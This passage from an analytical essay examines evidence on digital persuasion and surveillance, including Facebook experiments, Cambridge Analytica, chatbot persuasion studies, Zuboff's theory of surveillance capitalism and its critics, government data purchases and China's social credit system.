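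The Facebook experiments measured real votes, which makes them unusually good. But the method was old-fashioned social pressure. Facebook needed to know who people's friends were, but nothing about their fears or biology. The message also asked people to vote, which most of them already approved of, and didn't tell them whom to vote for.

The second experiment was about moods. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive posts from certain users' feeds and some of the negative posts from others', without asking any of the 689,003 people involved. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock counted the positive and negative words these people wrote and reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. The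 difference was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. These users also wrote about 3 percent less, which was a larger effect.

Counting words is also a crude way to measure feelings, since "not happy" contains a positive word. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reply that small effects add up on a network as large as Facebook, where even their weakest result would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The lack of consent upset the public. The journal's editor, Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), though he noted that the rules on consent didn't bind a private company. Zuboff's complaint that Facebook ran the experiment in secret is well founded, whatever the size of the effect.

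### Personality advertising and Cambridge Analytica

Neither experiment tailored its message to an individual's character, the practice Harari and many others feared most. Advertisers call this psychographic targeting, or microtargeting when it aims at very small groups. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested it in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), using Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. They made one set of advertisements for a beauty retailer to suit extraverts and another to suit introverts, and used people's Likes to guess who was which. Advertisements that matched people's personality got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than those that didn't.

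Those percentages sound large because the baseline was low. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, roughly one for every 8,000 women. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in 2018 that Facebook's software chooses who sees each advertisement, so the groups may have differed from the start. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* defends the study as impressive, but adds that it covered only two traits and never claimed that every individual can be targeted successfully.

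Later studies of political persuasion have had mixed results. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political advertisements matched to personality remained more persuasive than unmatched ones even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), messages that a language model wrote for particular kinds of people were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

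Cambridge Analytica said it could sway whole electorates. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted it as able to win voters over by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company got its Facebook data through a personality quiz that about 270,000 people took. Facebook's rules at the time also let the quiz collect data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated the total at up to 87 million people.

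Several official inquiries followed. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that the company had deceived people who took the quiz by promising not to collect their names. A British parliamentary committee warned that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices contributes to a "democratic crisis". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, carried out the most detailed technical investigation. It seized the company's computers and reported in October 2020 that the methods were mostly well-known ones using commonly available technology, that the company had probably exaggerated how much data it held, and that some of its staff had worried about the gap between its advertising and its work. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* says the company took part in the Vote Leave campaign, but the regulator found that the company had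 no role in the referendum beyond some early enquiries.

None of these inquiries measured how many votes the company changed, so they can't show that the number was zero. Research on campaigns in general suggests it was small. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which campaigns had contacted some American voters and left others alone. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. They also found effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day, but these had faded by the time people voted. Few of the experiments involved online advertising. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) interprets the same evidence as showing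 a slightly larger effect from political advertising, of less than one percentage point.

An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects that cancel out, an objection that *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes to much of the research. In 2023 Minali Aggarwal and colleagues reported an experiment with two million voters in five American states, in which a campaign spent $8.9 million on online advertisements against Donald Trump in 2020. Average turnout didn't change, but it rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people inclined to vote for Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among people inclined to vote for Trump. This is better evidence that political targeting works than anything known about Cambridge Analytica, though the advertisements changed turnout by less than one voter in a hundred in each group.

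### Chatbots that argue

Harari wrote in 2018 that we might have to deal with "hordes of bots" that press our emotional buttons better than our mothers do. Bots then could post slogans but could barely sustain an argument, which language models can now do. Researchers have since measured how well these models argue.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. The average setup moved opinion by 9.4 points. A setup designed to be as persuasive as possible would move it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first.

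Personal data added very little to the models' persuasiveness. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender, party and similar facts. This information added 0.43 points on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive, about five times the gain from personal data. Reframing the argument to suit the listener's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction.

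The companion study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, dealt with candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The bot moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, as Vargiu and Nai report. In Canada and Poland, opponents of the bot's candidate moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland reported changing how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, attributes the effect to the large number of claims the bots made, not to psychological manipulation.

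A well-known experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), found a larger effect from personal data. In it, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those details, it had no reliable advantage. But the experiment was about a hundredth the size of Hackenburg's and had a very wide margin of error, so the smaller effect is probably closer to the truth.

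The newest evidence compares AI with expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare for about eight hours. AI was still more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points, and more persuasive than professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

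The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, it lost its lead over debaters who had since trained against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The advantage thus seems to come from overwhelming people with information, which depends mostly on computing power, the C in Harari's formula, and requires no biological knowledge and hardly any personal data.

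Some of the information was false. In the 2025 experiments, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 percent otherwise. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. This is a danger to democracy, but it differs from the one Harari described because the listener is weighing reasons, with no good way to check them.

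Most of the change in opinion also wore off:

| Persuader and subject | Change straight afterwards (0–100 scale) | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, British political issues (2025 study) | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of the effect after one month, for the one model followed up |
| Chatbots, US presidential candidates | 2–3 points | about a third after one month |
| Chatbots, British policy issues (2026 study) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
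| Human persuaders, same issues | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to tell from zero |

AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect.

All these experiments used volunteers who had agreed to sit through a conversation (median length 14 minutes in the 2026 study), which most voters probably wouldn't do. But a few facts about age and party are a poor substitute for the years of messages, purchases and pulse readings that Harari has in mind, and nobody has tested those. A chatbot can also learn about people from their replies. In the 2025 study, conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message by the same model, and some of that may come from answering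 each person's objections. The experiments therefore count against the idea that stored personal data is already the key to persuasion, but they can't rule out that it will be later.

### What a small effect can do in an election

In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. Suppose a social network had shown the 2010 reminder only to supporters of his opponent, Al Gore. If the reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, the network would have had to reach about 138,000 of them (537 ÷ 0.0039) to make up the difference. With the 2012 effect of 0.24 points, it would have had to reach about 224,000. Reaching a million would have produced 3,900 extra votes by the first estimate and 2,400 by the second, but only 300 at the bottom of the 2012 margin of error. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned of such selective reminders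 in 2014 and called the practice digital gerrymandering.

Changing someone's mind counts double, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. In Florida, 269 people would have been enough, about one voter in 22,000. Say a campaign gets one percent of six million voters to talk to a chatbot, one in 25 of them changes sides, and a third of those stick with it until election day. That makes 800 voters and a swing of 1,600 votes. (The one in 25 is what people told researchers, and real votes may be harder to move.)

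But the same methods can do little in an election that isn't close. If the margin in a state with six million voters is five percentage points, or 300,000 votes, a network using the 2010 reminder would have to show it to 77 million supporters of the losing side. Even in the close election, 996 of every 1,000 people who see the message do what they would have done anyway. The sender also has to guess which state will be close, and hope that no employee talks to a journalist and that the other side isn't sending reminders too.

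Harari's claim about elections is much stronger than this. He writes that a facade of free voting may remain while the public loses actual control, and that once somebody can manipulate the human heart "reliably, cheaply, and at scale", democratic politics will become an emotional puppet show. Chatbots are cheap and work at scale, but an effect that shrinks from 12.9 points to 1.9 isn't reliable. That kind of control would also require one side to be the only one with the technology, and parties in a free election can all use the same models. Harari could answer that someone who tips every close election would gain a great deal of power without controlling any individual voter. That is true, and it is a good reason to worry about a company that owns both the network and the model, though elections that weren't close could still go against it.

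Rulers already stage facade elections by simpler means than monitoring voters' bodies. *Spin Dictators* (2022), by Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, describes autocrats who hold elections but control most of the media and keep serious rivals out. Before Russia's 2024 presidential election, officials barred Boris Nadezhdin, who opposed the war in Ukraine, from running by rejecting some of the signatures he had collected.

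A government like that could also block foreign chatbots and offer its own, so that no rival countered its arguments. People might distrust the government's chatbot, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT became less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. But the people in that experiment had only three exchanges with the model and could ask someone else afterwards. Nobody has yet measured the effect of talking every day for years to the only chatbot available.

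## Surveillance capitalism and instrumentarian power

A government that wanted everyone to rely on its own chatbot would have to get rid of the others. Zuboff thinks a few private companies have gained a comparable hold over people without compulsion, because people came to them for search results, maps and news of their friends. Unlike Harari, who starts with what a ruler might do with new technology, Zuboff starts with what a company short of money did with the records its users left behind.

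### From leftover data to predictions

Every online service collects data as it runs. A search engine records what people type, which result they click and how soon they come back to try another. Some of this data improves the service. If thousands of people misspell a word and then correct it, the engine can learn to correct it for them. Zuboff accepts this use because the people who supplied the data benefit. Her objection begins with "behavioural surplus", the data a company collects beyond what it needs to provide or improve the service.

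Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, describes a chain in which each step creates pressure for the next:

1. The company treats the surplus as its own property.
2. Machine learning turns it into "prediction products", which are estimates of what a person or group will do now, soon or later.
3. The company sells these to other businesses in "behavioural futures markets". Advertisers were the first buyers, and insurers, retailers and others followed.
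4. Buyers prefer accurate predictions, so companies compete to collect more data (economies of scale).
5. When volume is no longer enough, they look for new kinds of data from the street, the home and the body, including signs of mood such as a catch in the voice (economies of scope).
6. The surest way to predict what people will do is to get them to do it, so companies begin to intervene (economies of action).

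In Zuboff's theory, users are the source of a raw material, their private experience, and the customers are the businesses that buy predictions made from it. She therefore thinks the common saying that if a service is free, you are the product is too flattering to users. She borrows from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued in 1944 that market society had turned human life into labour, nature into land and exchange into money. Zuboff adds private experience to his list.

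Zuboff also argues that the right to decide what stays secret has passed from many people to a few companies. She rejects the usual complaint that privacy is disappearing, since Google keeps a great deal private.

### Google after 2001

Zuboff traces surveillance capitalism to Google. At the start of the century, the company had an admired search engine but little revenue. Its engineers used search logs to improve results, but advertisers still chose which search terms their ads would appear beside. When the dot-com bubble burst and investors grew impatient, Google's leaders decided to use the logs to predict which ad a user was most likely to click.

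An invented example shows why a better guess is worth money. A florist and a shoe shop want the same space on a results page, and each pays only when somebody clicks. The florist offers $1 a click and the shoe shop 50 cents. If 1 percent of users would click on the florist's ad and 4 percent on the shoe shop's, a thousand showings earn Google $10 from the florist or $20 from the shoe shop. If Google looked only at the bids, it would choose the florist and lose half the money. (In a real auction of this kind, the winner usually pays a little less than it bid.)

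Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Its founders saw early how far the method might go. Larry Page told colleagues in 2001 that sensors, storage and cameras were cheap, and that "Your whole life will be searchable." Page also worried about drawing attention to the data. According to Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive whom Zuboff cites, Page questioned whether the company should keep a lobby screen that showed visitors live searches.

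Zuboff probably gives personal data too much credit for Google's growth in these early years. Someone who types "cheap flights to Rome" has told Google what they want to buy, and Google can sell an ad on that search without knowing anything else about them. Google didn't start targeting ads by people's browsing interests until March 2009. Zuboff's *Caveat Usor* cites accounts by Google scientists of methods for inferring facts that users had chosen not to give, so the company had the idea much earlier. But keywords and a clever ad auction could explain much of the growth.

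"Behavioural futures market" is also a looser term than it sounds. In a wheat futures market, a baker and a farmer agree today on the price of wheat for delivery in September. Google's advertisers pay for a click or a display, while Google keeps its behavioural predictions to itself and uses them to choose the ad. It sells access to people's attention rather than records of their behaviour. Other companies sell such records, including to governments.

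### Cars and Pokémon

The car industry is good evidence of the pressure to collect new kinds of data. In 2018 Jim Hackett, then head of Ford, said on a podcast that 100 million people sat in Ford vehicles and that the company could profit from their data as Facebook and Google did. Ford's lending business already knew what its customers earned, where they worked and whether they were married.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors of recording drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and selling data on their driving without proper consent. The data reached insurers, who could use it to set their prices. A carmaker had become a seller of behavioural data, much as Zuboff expected. But a year later the FTC finalised an order that bars the company for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies.

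Her best-known example of intervention is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game in which players walk real streets to catch cartoon creatures on their screens. Google incubated the project under John Hanke, who had led its mapping operations, then spun off his company, Niantic, and remained its principal investor.

All the steps of the theory appear in this one game. A player's phone has to report its position for the game to work, and Niantic collects a detailed record of where people walk and which rewards attract them. It can then offer to bring customers to businesses. McDonald's and Starbucks paid to become places where players could collect rewards. Shops paid for visits, or "footfall", as online advertisers pay for clicks. Zuboff calls the players unwitting pawns in a second game they couldn't see.

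They could see some of it, because McDonald's in Japan announced its deal publicly and its restaurants appeared in the game under the company's name. It's also easier to lead people past a particular restaurant when they are already out walking than to change what they want. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told Zuboff that the technology could make people do things, even if it's "just five percent of people". The experiments on persuasion suggest that even five percent may be optimistic.

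Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, finds this the weakest part of the theory. She can't tell what a person's "original" behaviour would have been, or who exactly buys the modified behaviour. She also notes that Zuboff takes many of her claims from companies' publicity, and that companies selling persuasion have good reason to exaggerate how well it works. Zuboff interviewed 52 data scientists, but Hafermalz wanted more about the technical limits they struggle with.

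### Certainty without terror

Instrumentarian power is Zuboff's name for the power to know and shape behaviour through digital devices for someone else's purposes. It doesn't depend on terror or on what people believe. It works through Big Other, the privately owned network of sensors and smart devices. Unlike Big Brother, the dictator in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Big Other isn't meant to win people's love. *All-seeing glass eye*, an extract from Zuboff's book, calls this "radical indifference", because the system measures what people do but not what it means to them.

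She traces this outlook to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whom she argued with as a graduate student at Harvard. Skinner thought psychology should study observable behaviour, and that a well-designed environment could produce good behaviour without appealing to anyone's free will.

Zuboff insists that people who call Google totalitarian misidentify the danger. The table compares her accounts of totalitarian and instrumentarian power with Harari's digital dictatorship.

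| | Totalitarianism | Instrumentarian power | Digital dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Terror and propaganda | Networked devices that record and steer behaviour | Centralised data and AI, with police behind them |
| Aim | To remake society and the soul according to an ideology | Predictable behaviour that earns money | Obedience, and an advantage over freer societies |
| Interest in belief | Demands inner loyalty | None | Looks for hidden disloyalty |
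| Violence | Essential, up to mass murder | Unnecessary | Ready for those the system catches |
| Who rules | A leader and a party | Companies that nobody elected, serving business customers | A small elite |

The contrast is useful but too sharp, because Zuboff compares Google with totalitarianism at its most extreme. Many later communist rulers settled for outward compliance. In a 1978 essay, the Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. Nobody cares whether he believes it, as long as he puts it up. An indifferent system can therefore serve a dictatorship quite well if somebody else decides what behaviour to demand.

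### A coup from above

Zuboff begins *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* with an eight-part definition of the term. The last part describes "a coup from above" that overthrows the people's sovereignty. She calls it a *coup de gens*, an overthrow of the people, rather than a coup d'état, because technology companies take over decisions that used to belong to individuals but leave the government in place. Elections continue, but people lose control over what others know about them, and with it some of the independence of mind that democracy relies on.

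Zuboff calls the outcome a form of "tyranny", as La Vie des idées' *Surveil and Predict* points out, but she also says that democracies could still outlaw surveillance capitalism. If they can, the people have kept their sovereignty and failed to use it. "Coup" therefore seems too strong a word, although it does convey that nobody voted for the change.

### Where Zuboff and Harari part

Harari and Zuboff both fear elites who no longer need ordinary people. Harari expects automation to bring this about, while Zuboff thinks the large internet companies have largely reached this point already. By her figures, General Motors was worth about $225 billion at its peak in 1965 and employed 735,000 people. At the end of 2016, Google was worth $532 billion and had never employed more than 75,000 people, while Facebook was worth $332 billion and had employed no more than 18,000. That is roughly $300,000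 of market value per worker at General Motors, $7 million at Google and $18 million at Facebook.

General Motors also sold its cars to ordinary people, so it needed them to have decent wages. Zuboff argues that this mutual dependence helped democracy grow in Britain and America, and that companies paid by advertisers have escaped it. They haven't escaped it entirely, because advertisers want customers who can afford to buy things, and they would leave Facebook if its users did. But users find it hard to leave together, since each of them stays because the others are there.

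The two writers disagree more clearly about who should hold data. In April 2020 Apple and Google announced software that let phones warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19 and kept the record of contacts on the phones. Britain and France wanted apps that would send more of this information to a central server, but the companies wouldn't change their systems to make that easier. Britain dropped its own design in June and switched to Apple and Google's.

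Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, treats the episode as a case of companies subjugating democratic governments that were desperate to fight a pandemic. The companies did rather well by Harari's standard, since they stopped a large pool of data from forming in one place. But Zuboff thinks elected governments should have made this public health decision, rather than two companies. A society can avoid the concentration of data that Harari fears and still have the concentration of private authority that Zuboff describes.

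### When governments buy the data

Critics have accused Zuboff of neglecting the state. The Marxist writers John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney had used the term "surveillance capitalism" in *Monthly Review* in 2014. They gave the American military a central part in their history, whereas Zuboff puts Google at the centre. Hafermalz also finds it unclear how Zuboff's indifferent Big Other fits with governments that use surveillance to control people.

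The charge is only partly fair. Zuboff argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American security agencies sheltered and imitated the companies because they wanted the same abilities. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress for an online privacy law, but it dropped the request in October 2001 under a new chairman. Grewal, in Blue Labyrinths, uses this history against Zuboff's later work, arguing that if an emergency in government helped surveillance capitalism to grow, the companies can't be the root cause of every threat to democracy, and she needs a theory of politics as well as markets.

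In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff argues that when a company doesn't care what its data is used for, people with their own purposes can exploit it like parasites. Her example is Cambridge Analytica, which took data and methods developed for advertising and used them in politics. She quotes the cyber-security expert Martin Libicki, who asked "why collect what can be stolen?"

Governments can often buy personal data instead of stealing it. When someone opens an app that carries advertising, an automated exchange may send details of the phone, sometimes including its location, to many potential bidders in a fraction of a second. All of them see the data, even though only one wins the ad space. In December 2024 the FTC accused the data broker Mobilewalla of keeping information from auctions it had lost. Another broker, Gravy Analytics, claimed to process 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices.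 Its subsidiary Venntel sold location data to American government agencies.

In 2018 the Supreme Court had ruled, in *Carpenter v. United States*, that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. Several agencies took the view that this doesn't stop them from buying similar records on the open market. The practice continued into 2025 and 2026:

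- A clearing house owned by major American airlines sold the Department of Homeland Security access to passengers' flight records. After reporters and members of Congress objected, it said in November 2025 that it would end the programme.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought a tool called Webloc, with which an officer can mark an area on a map and see which phones have been there. In January 2026 it asked companies what other advertising and location data they could offer its investigators.

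Zuboff's theory and Harari's come closest on how governments get data. Harari assumed that a government that disregards privacy can pool more data than one that respects it. But a democracy that strictly limits its own police can end up with much of the same data if it lets companies collect it and agencies buy it. A future government with worse intentions would inherit those suppliers and contracts.

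Ownership can also change. In 2025 Niantic sold Pokémon Go to Scopely, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund ultimately owns. There is no public evidence that the Saudi government has looked at players' movements. But location records that Niantic collected to bring people to restaurants could also reveal where an exiled dissident walks every evening.

Google's recent behaviour fits Zuboff's theory less well, since she argues that competition drives such companies to collect ever more data. Police used to ask Google for a list of every phone near a crime, and in 2020 it received more than 11,000 of these "geofence" warrants. In December 2023 it announced that it would move Maps location history from its servers to users' own phones, where it couldn't search everyone's history at once. Google gave up a valuable central store of data, perhaps because the requests had become a nuisance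 and a risk to its reputation.

### Is surveillance the problem, or capitalism?

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, had admired the articles in which Zuboff first developed her ideas, but the book disappointed him. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, Morozov (2019) argues that she emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism. He thinks her explanation is circular, since on her account surveillance capitalists gather data because surveillance capitalism requires it. He finds it simpler to say that companies want profits and power over their markets, and will spy on people when it helps and use other methods when it doesn't.

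Much of the data Amazon collects makes deliveries faster and recommendations better, which puts it on the harmless side of Zuboff's line. But Amazon can use the same data to drive its warehouse staff harder or compete with the small sellers who depend on its website. Zuboff objects mainly to the surplus, meaning data collected beyond what is needed to improve the service, so her theory hardly covers these uses.

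Zuboff could reply that a particular form of capitalism can be worth naming and banning even if the profit motive survives, just as countries outlawed child labour without abandoning capitalism. Whether a ban on surveillance would change much depends on how easily companies can find a substitute. Apple provided a partial test in 2021, when it began to make iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused. Meta, Facebook's parent company, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or some 8 percent of the previous year's revenue. Behavioural data from outside its own apps was evidently valuable, but by 2024 Meta's revenue was about 40 percent higher than in 2021, because it had improved its AI and made better use of the data it still had. Morozov's idea of the adaptable capitalist seems to describe Meta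 in those years better than Zuboff's theory does.

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow shares Zuboff's alarm but blames monopoly. In Pluralistic's *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), he says she gives technology companies far too much credit by writing as if they had built a "mind-control ray". He argues that if the dominant search engine gives a wrong answer, people will believe it because they look nowhere else. When four or five companies run an industry, they can also agree on the laws they want and pay lobbyists to get them. Charging users would not solve the problem, since a monopolist can exploit paying customers too.

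In Doctorow's account, companies can help dictators without predicting or modifying anyone's behaviour. Apple alone decides which apps an ordinary iPhone can run. The Chinese government noticed this and ordered Apple to remove apps that protected people's privacy from the state. Doctorow still worries about the files that companies keep on people, because someone could use them to compromise opponents of the status quo, much as in the blackmail Harari described at Davos.

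Zuboff's answer, as Hafermalz summarises it, is that breaking up a surveillance capitalist produces more surveillance capitalists. A traditional monopolist corners a market to raise prices, but these companies want to corner the supply of data. Ten small search engines might compete by spying more on their users. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The September 2025 remedy left the company whole but ordered it to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. That should help competition, as Doctorow would want, but by giving the data to more companies.

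The security expert Bruce Schneier concluded in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Schneier on Security, 2020) that Doctorow and Zuboff were both right. This seems correct about the harms, but their remedies can conflict. Doctorow better explains why people can't leave, and his explanation doesn't require the machines to be very good at persuasion. Zuboff better explains why a small, obscure company with no monopoly might know where a billion phones are.

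### Can democracy live with it?

By 2022 Zuboff had hardened her position. She wrote in *Organization Theory* of surveillance capitalism and democracy that "It is not possible to have both." She describes four stages. Companies first turn behaviour into a commodity, which destroys privacy and fills public debate with whatever holds attention. They then concentrate knowledge and the experts who can use it. Next they learn to steer behaviour from a distance, and finally they control systems that governments can't do without. At each stage they take over some function of government, so they gain power at democracy's expense. She argues that regulation can't make this safe because it treats only the symptoms, and that democracies have to abolish the early steps on which the later harms depend.

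The paper also widens the theory by counting Apple among the surveillance capitalist giants. The 2019 book had described surveillance capitalism as an outside threat to Apple and a subject of dispute within the company. As the category grows to include companies that earn most of their money from selling phones or software, it gets harder to say what evidence would count against the theory.

Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalism and democracy can't coexist is probably too strong. Norwegians and Danes have used Google and Facebook as heavily as almost anyone for more than fifteen years, and their countries remain among the most democratic in the world. Zuboff can answer that the damage is slow, but she doesn't say when it should show. Her narrower argument, that companies profit from misinformation because it holds attention, is easier to believe and could be true even if the two can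 coexist.

Since January 2026 Californians have been able to use a single request to ask every registered data broker, more than 500 companies, to delete their data. The law required brokers to start processing these requests in August. Since April 2025 a federal rule has restricted bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and a few other countries. But the federal government has been less willing to limit its own purchases. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. The FTC's order against Gravy Analytics also makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

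The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. That November it proposed to loosen parts of the EU's data protection law, partly to help companies develop AI. These measures change the terms on which companies collect data, but Zuboff wants the business abolished.

### Advertising inside AI assistants

Conversations with AI assistants may become the richest source of behavioural surplus so far. People tell chatbots directly about their debts, illnesses and marriages, so companies have much less to infer. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. It initially excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Users elsewhere could avoid the change only by not talking to the assistant, though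 Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to target ads.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for people on the free and cheapest paid plans. It said that the ads would be separate from the answers and wouldn't influence them, that it wouldn't sell conversations to advertisers, and that users could turn off personalisation. Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising and mocked the idea of ads in AI assistants in its Super Bowl advertising.

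The makers of AI assistants are in a similar position to Google in 2001, with a popular service, enormous costs and investors who want revenue. But millions of people and companies pay for AI assistants directly, so the makers still depend on ordinary customers, whereas Zuboff said surveillance capitalists no longer did. This makes advertising less likely to take over the whole industry, though people who can't afford a subscription may have to accept it.

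Assistants also make it harder to distinguish service data from surplus. Several AI companies train new models on users' conversations unless the users object. Because this improves the service, even private conversations would seem not to count as surplus under Zuboff's original definition. The state has already taken an interest in some conversations. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. The investigators, who were looking for the operator of a child abuse website, needed a judge's approval, which agencies have usually not sought when buying location data from brokers.

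## Surveillance in practice: China, Xinjiang and the West Bank

The books of 2016–2019 used real places to show where data and AI might lead. Most of their examples came from China, though Harari chose the West Bank. The most famous example, China's social credit system, has proved the least accurate. In Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, officials did not need a judge's approval to lock someone up for receiving phone calls from abroad.

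### China's social credit system

Webb treated China's social credit system as a warning sign, and Zuboff described it as instrumentarian power in the hands of an authoritarian state. Mike Pence, the American vice president, went further in October 2018, saying that China planned to have an "Orwellian" social credit score by 2020 that would control almost every part of people's lives. Many Western readers came to know a version in which an algorithm monitors all 1.4 billion Chinese people and gives each a score that determines whether they can get a loan or board a train.

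The plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in June 2014 doesn't mention such a number. The cabinet was worried about fraud, unsafe food and people who ignored court judgments, and it wanted more honesty in government, business, social life and the courts by 2020. Agencies would keep records of who broke the rules, share them, and reward or punish people and companies accordingly. Ministries, cities and companies went on to run several separate schemes, some of them older than the plan:

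| Scheme | Who runs it | Whom it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist (since 2013) | Supreme People's Court | People and companies that disobey a court judgment, usually by not paying | Stops them buying plane tickets, fast-train tickets and luxuries |
| Regulators' blacklists | Ministries and local agencies | Mostly companies | Restricts permits, contracts and subsidies |
| City pilots | Some dozens of local governments | Residents, in some places only volunteers | Adds and subtracts points, mostly for small rewards |
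| Sesame Credit (since 2015) | Ant, a payments company linked to the online retailer Alibaba | Customers who sign up | Gives a score from 350 to 950 that can replace a deposit |

The court blacklist has the harshest effects on individuals. By the end of 2018 it had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. It needs no AI, because courts already know who hasn't paid, but it can hurt the government's critics. Liu Hu, a journalist who had accused officials of corruption, lost a defamation case and discovered in 2017 that he couldn't book a flight.

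The city pilots came closest to Western descriptions of China's social credit system. In Rongcheng, a coastal city that Strittmatter visited for his book, residents started with 1,000 points. They gained points by volunteering and lost them for traffic offences, and local officials recorded much of this by hand. Suining county had tried a harsher scheme in 2010 that took points from people who petitioned the government. Chinese newspapers compared it to the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese occupiers had issued during the war.

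Many of the perks foreign journalists described came from scores run by private companies. According to AiPlusInfo, one woman told the BBC in 2015 that her good score let her book a Beijing hotel without a cash deposit. The dating site Baihe promoted the profiles of people who scored well. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018. More than 80 percent used a commercial scheme, but only 7 percent knew they were in a local government scheme. About 80 percent approved of social credit, though people in a dictatorship may not tell a surveyor what they think.

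The Chinese government has since restricted the scoring of individuals. In 2019 its planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. In December 2020 the State Council told officials to stop using credit records to punish people without a legal basis. In March 2025 the government published a guideline with 23 measures, whose main aims are a unified national market and fair competition. Companies that officials judge seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings, as Interesse explains in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. A general law on social credit has been in draft since November 2022, and the law firm CMS reports no further news of it.

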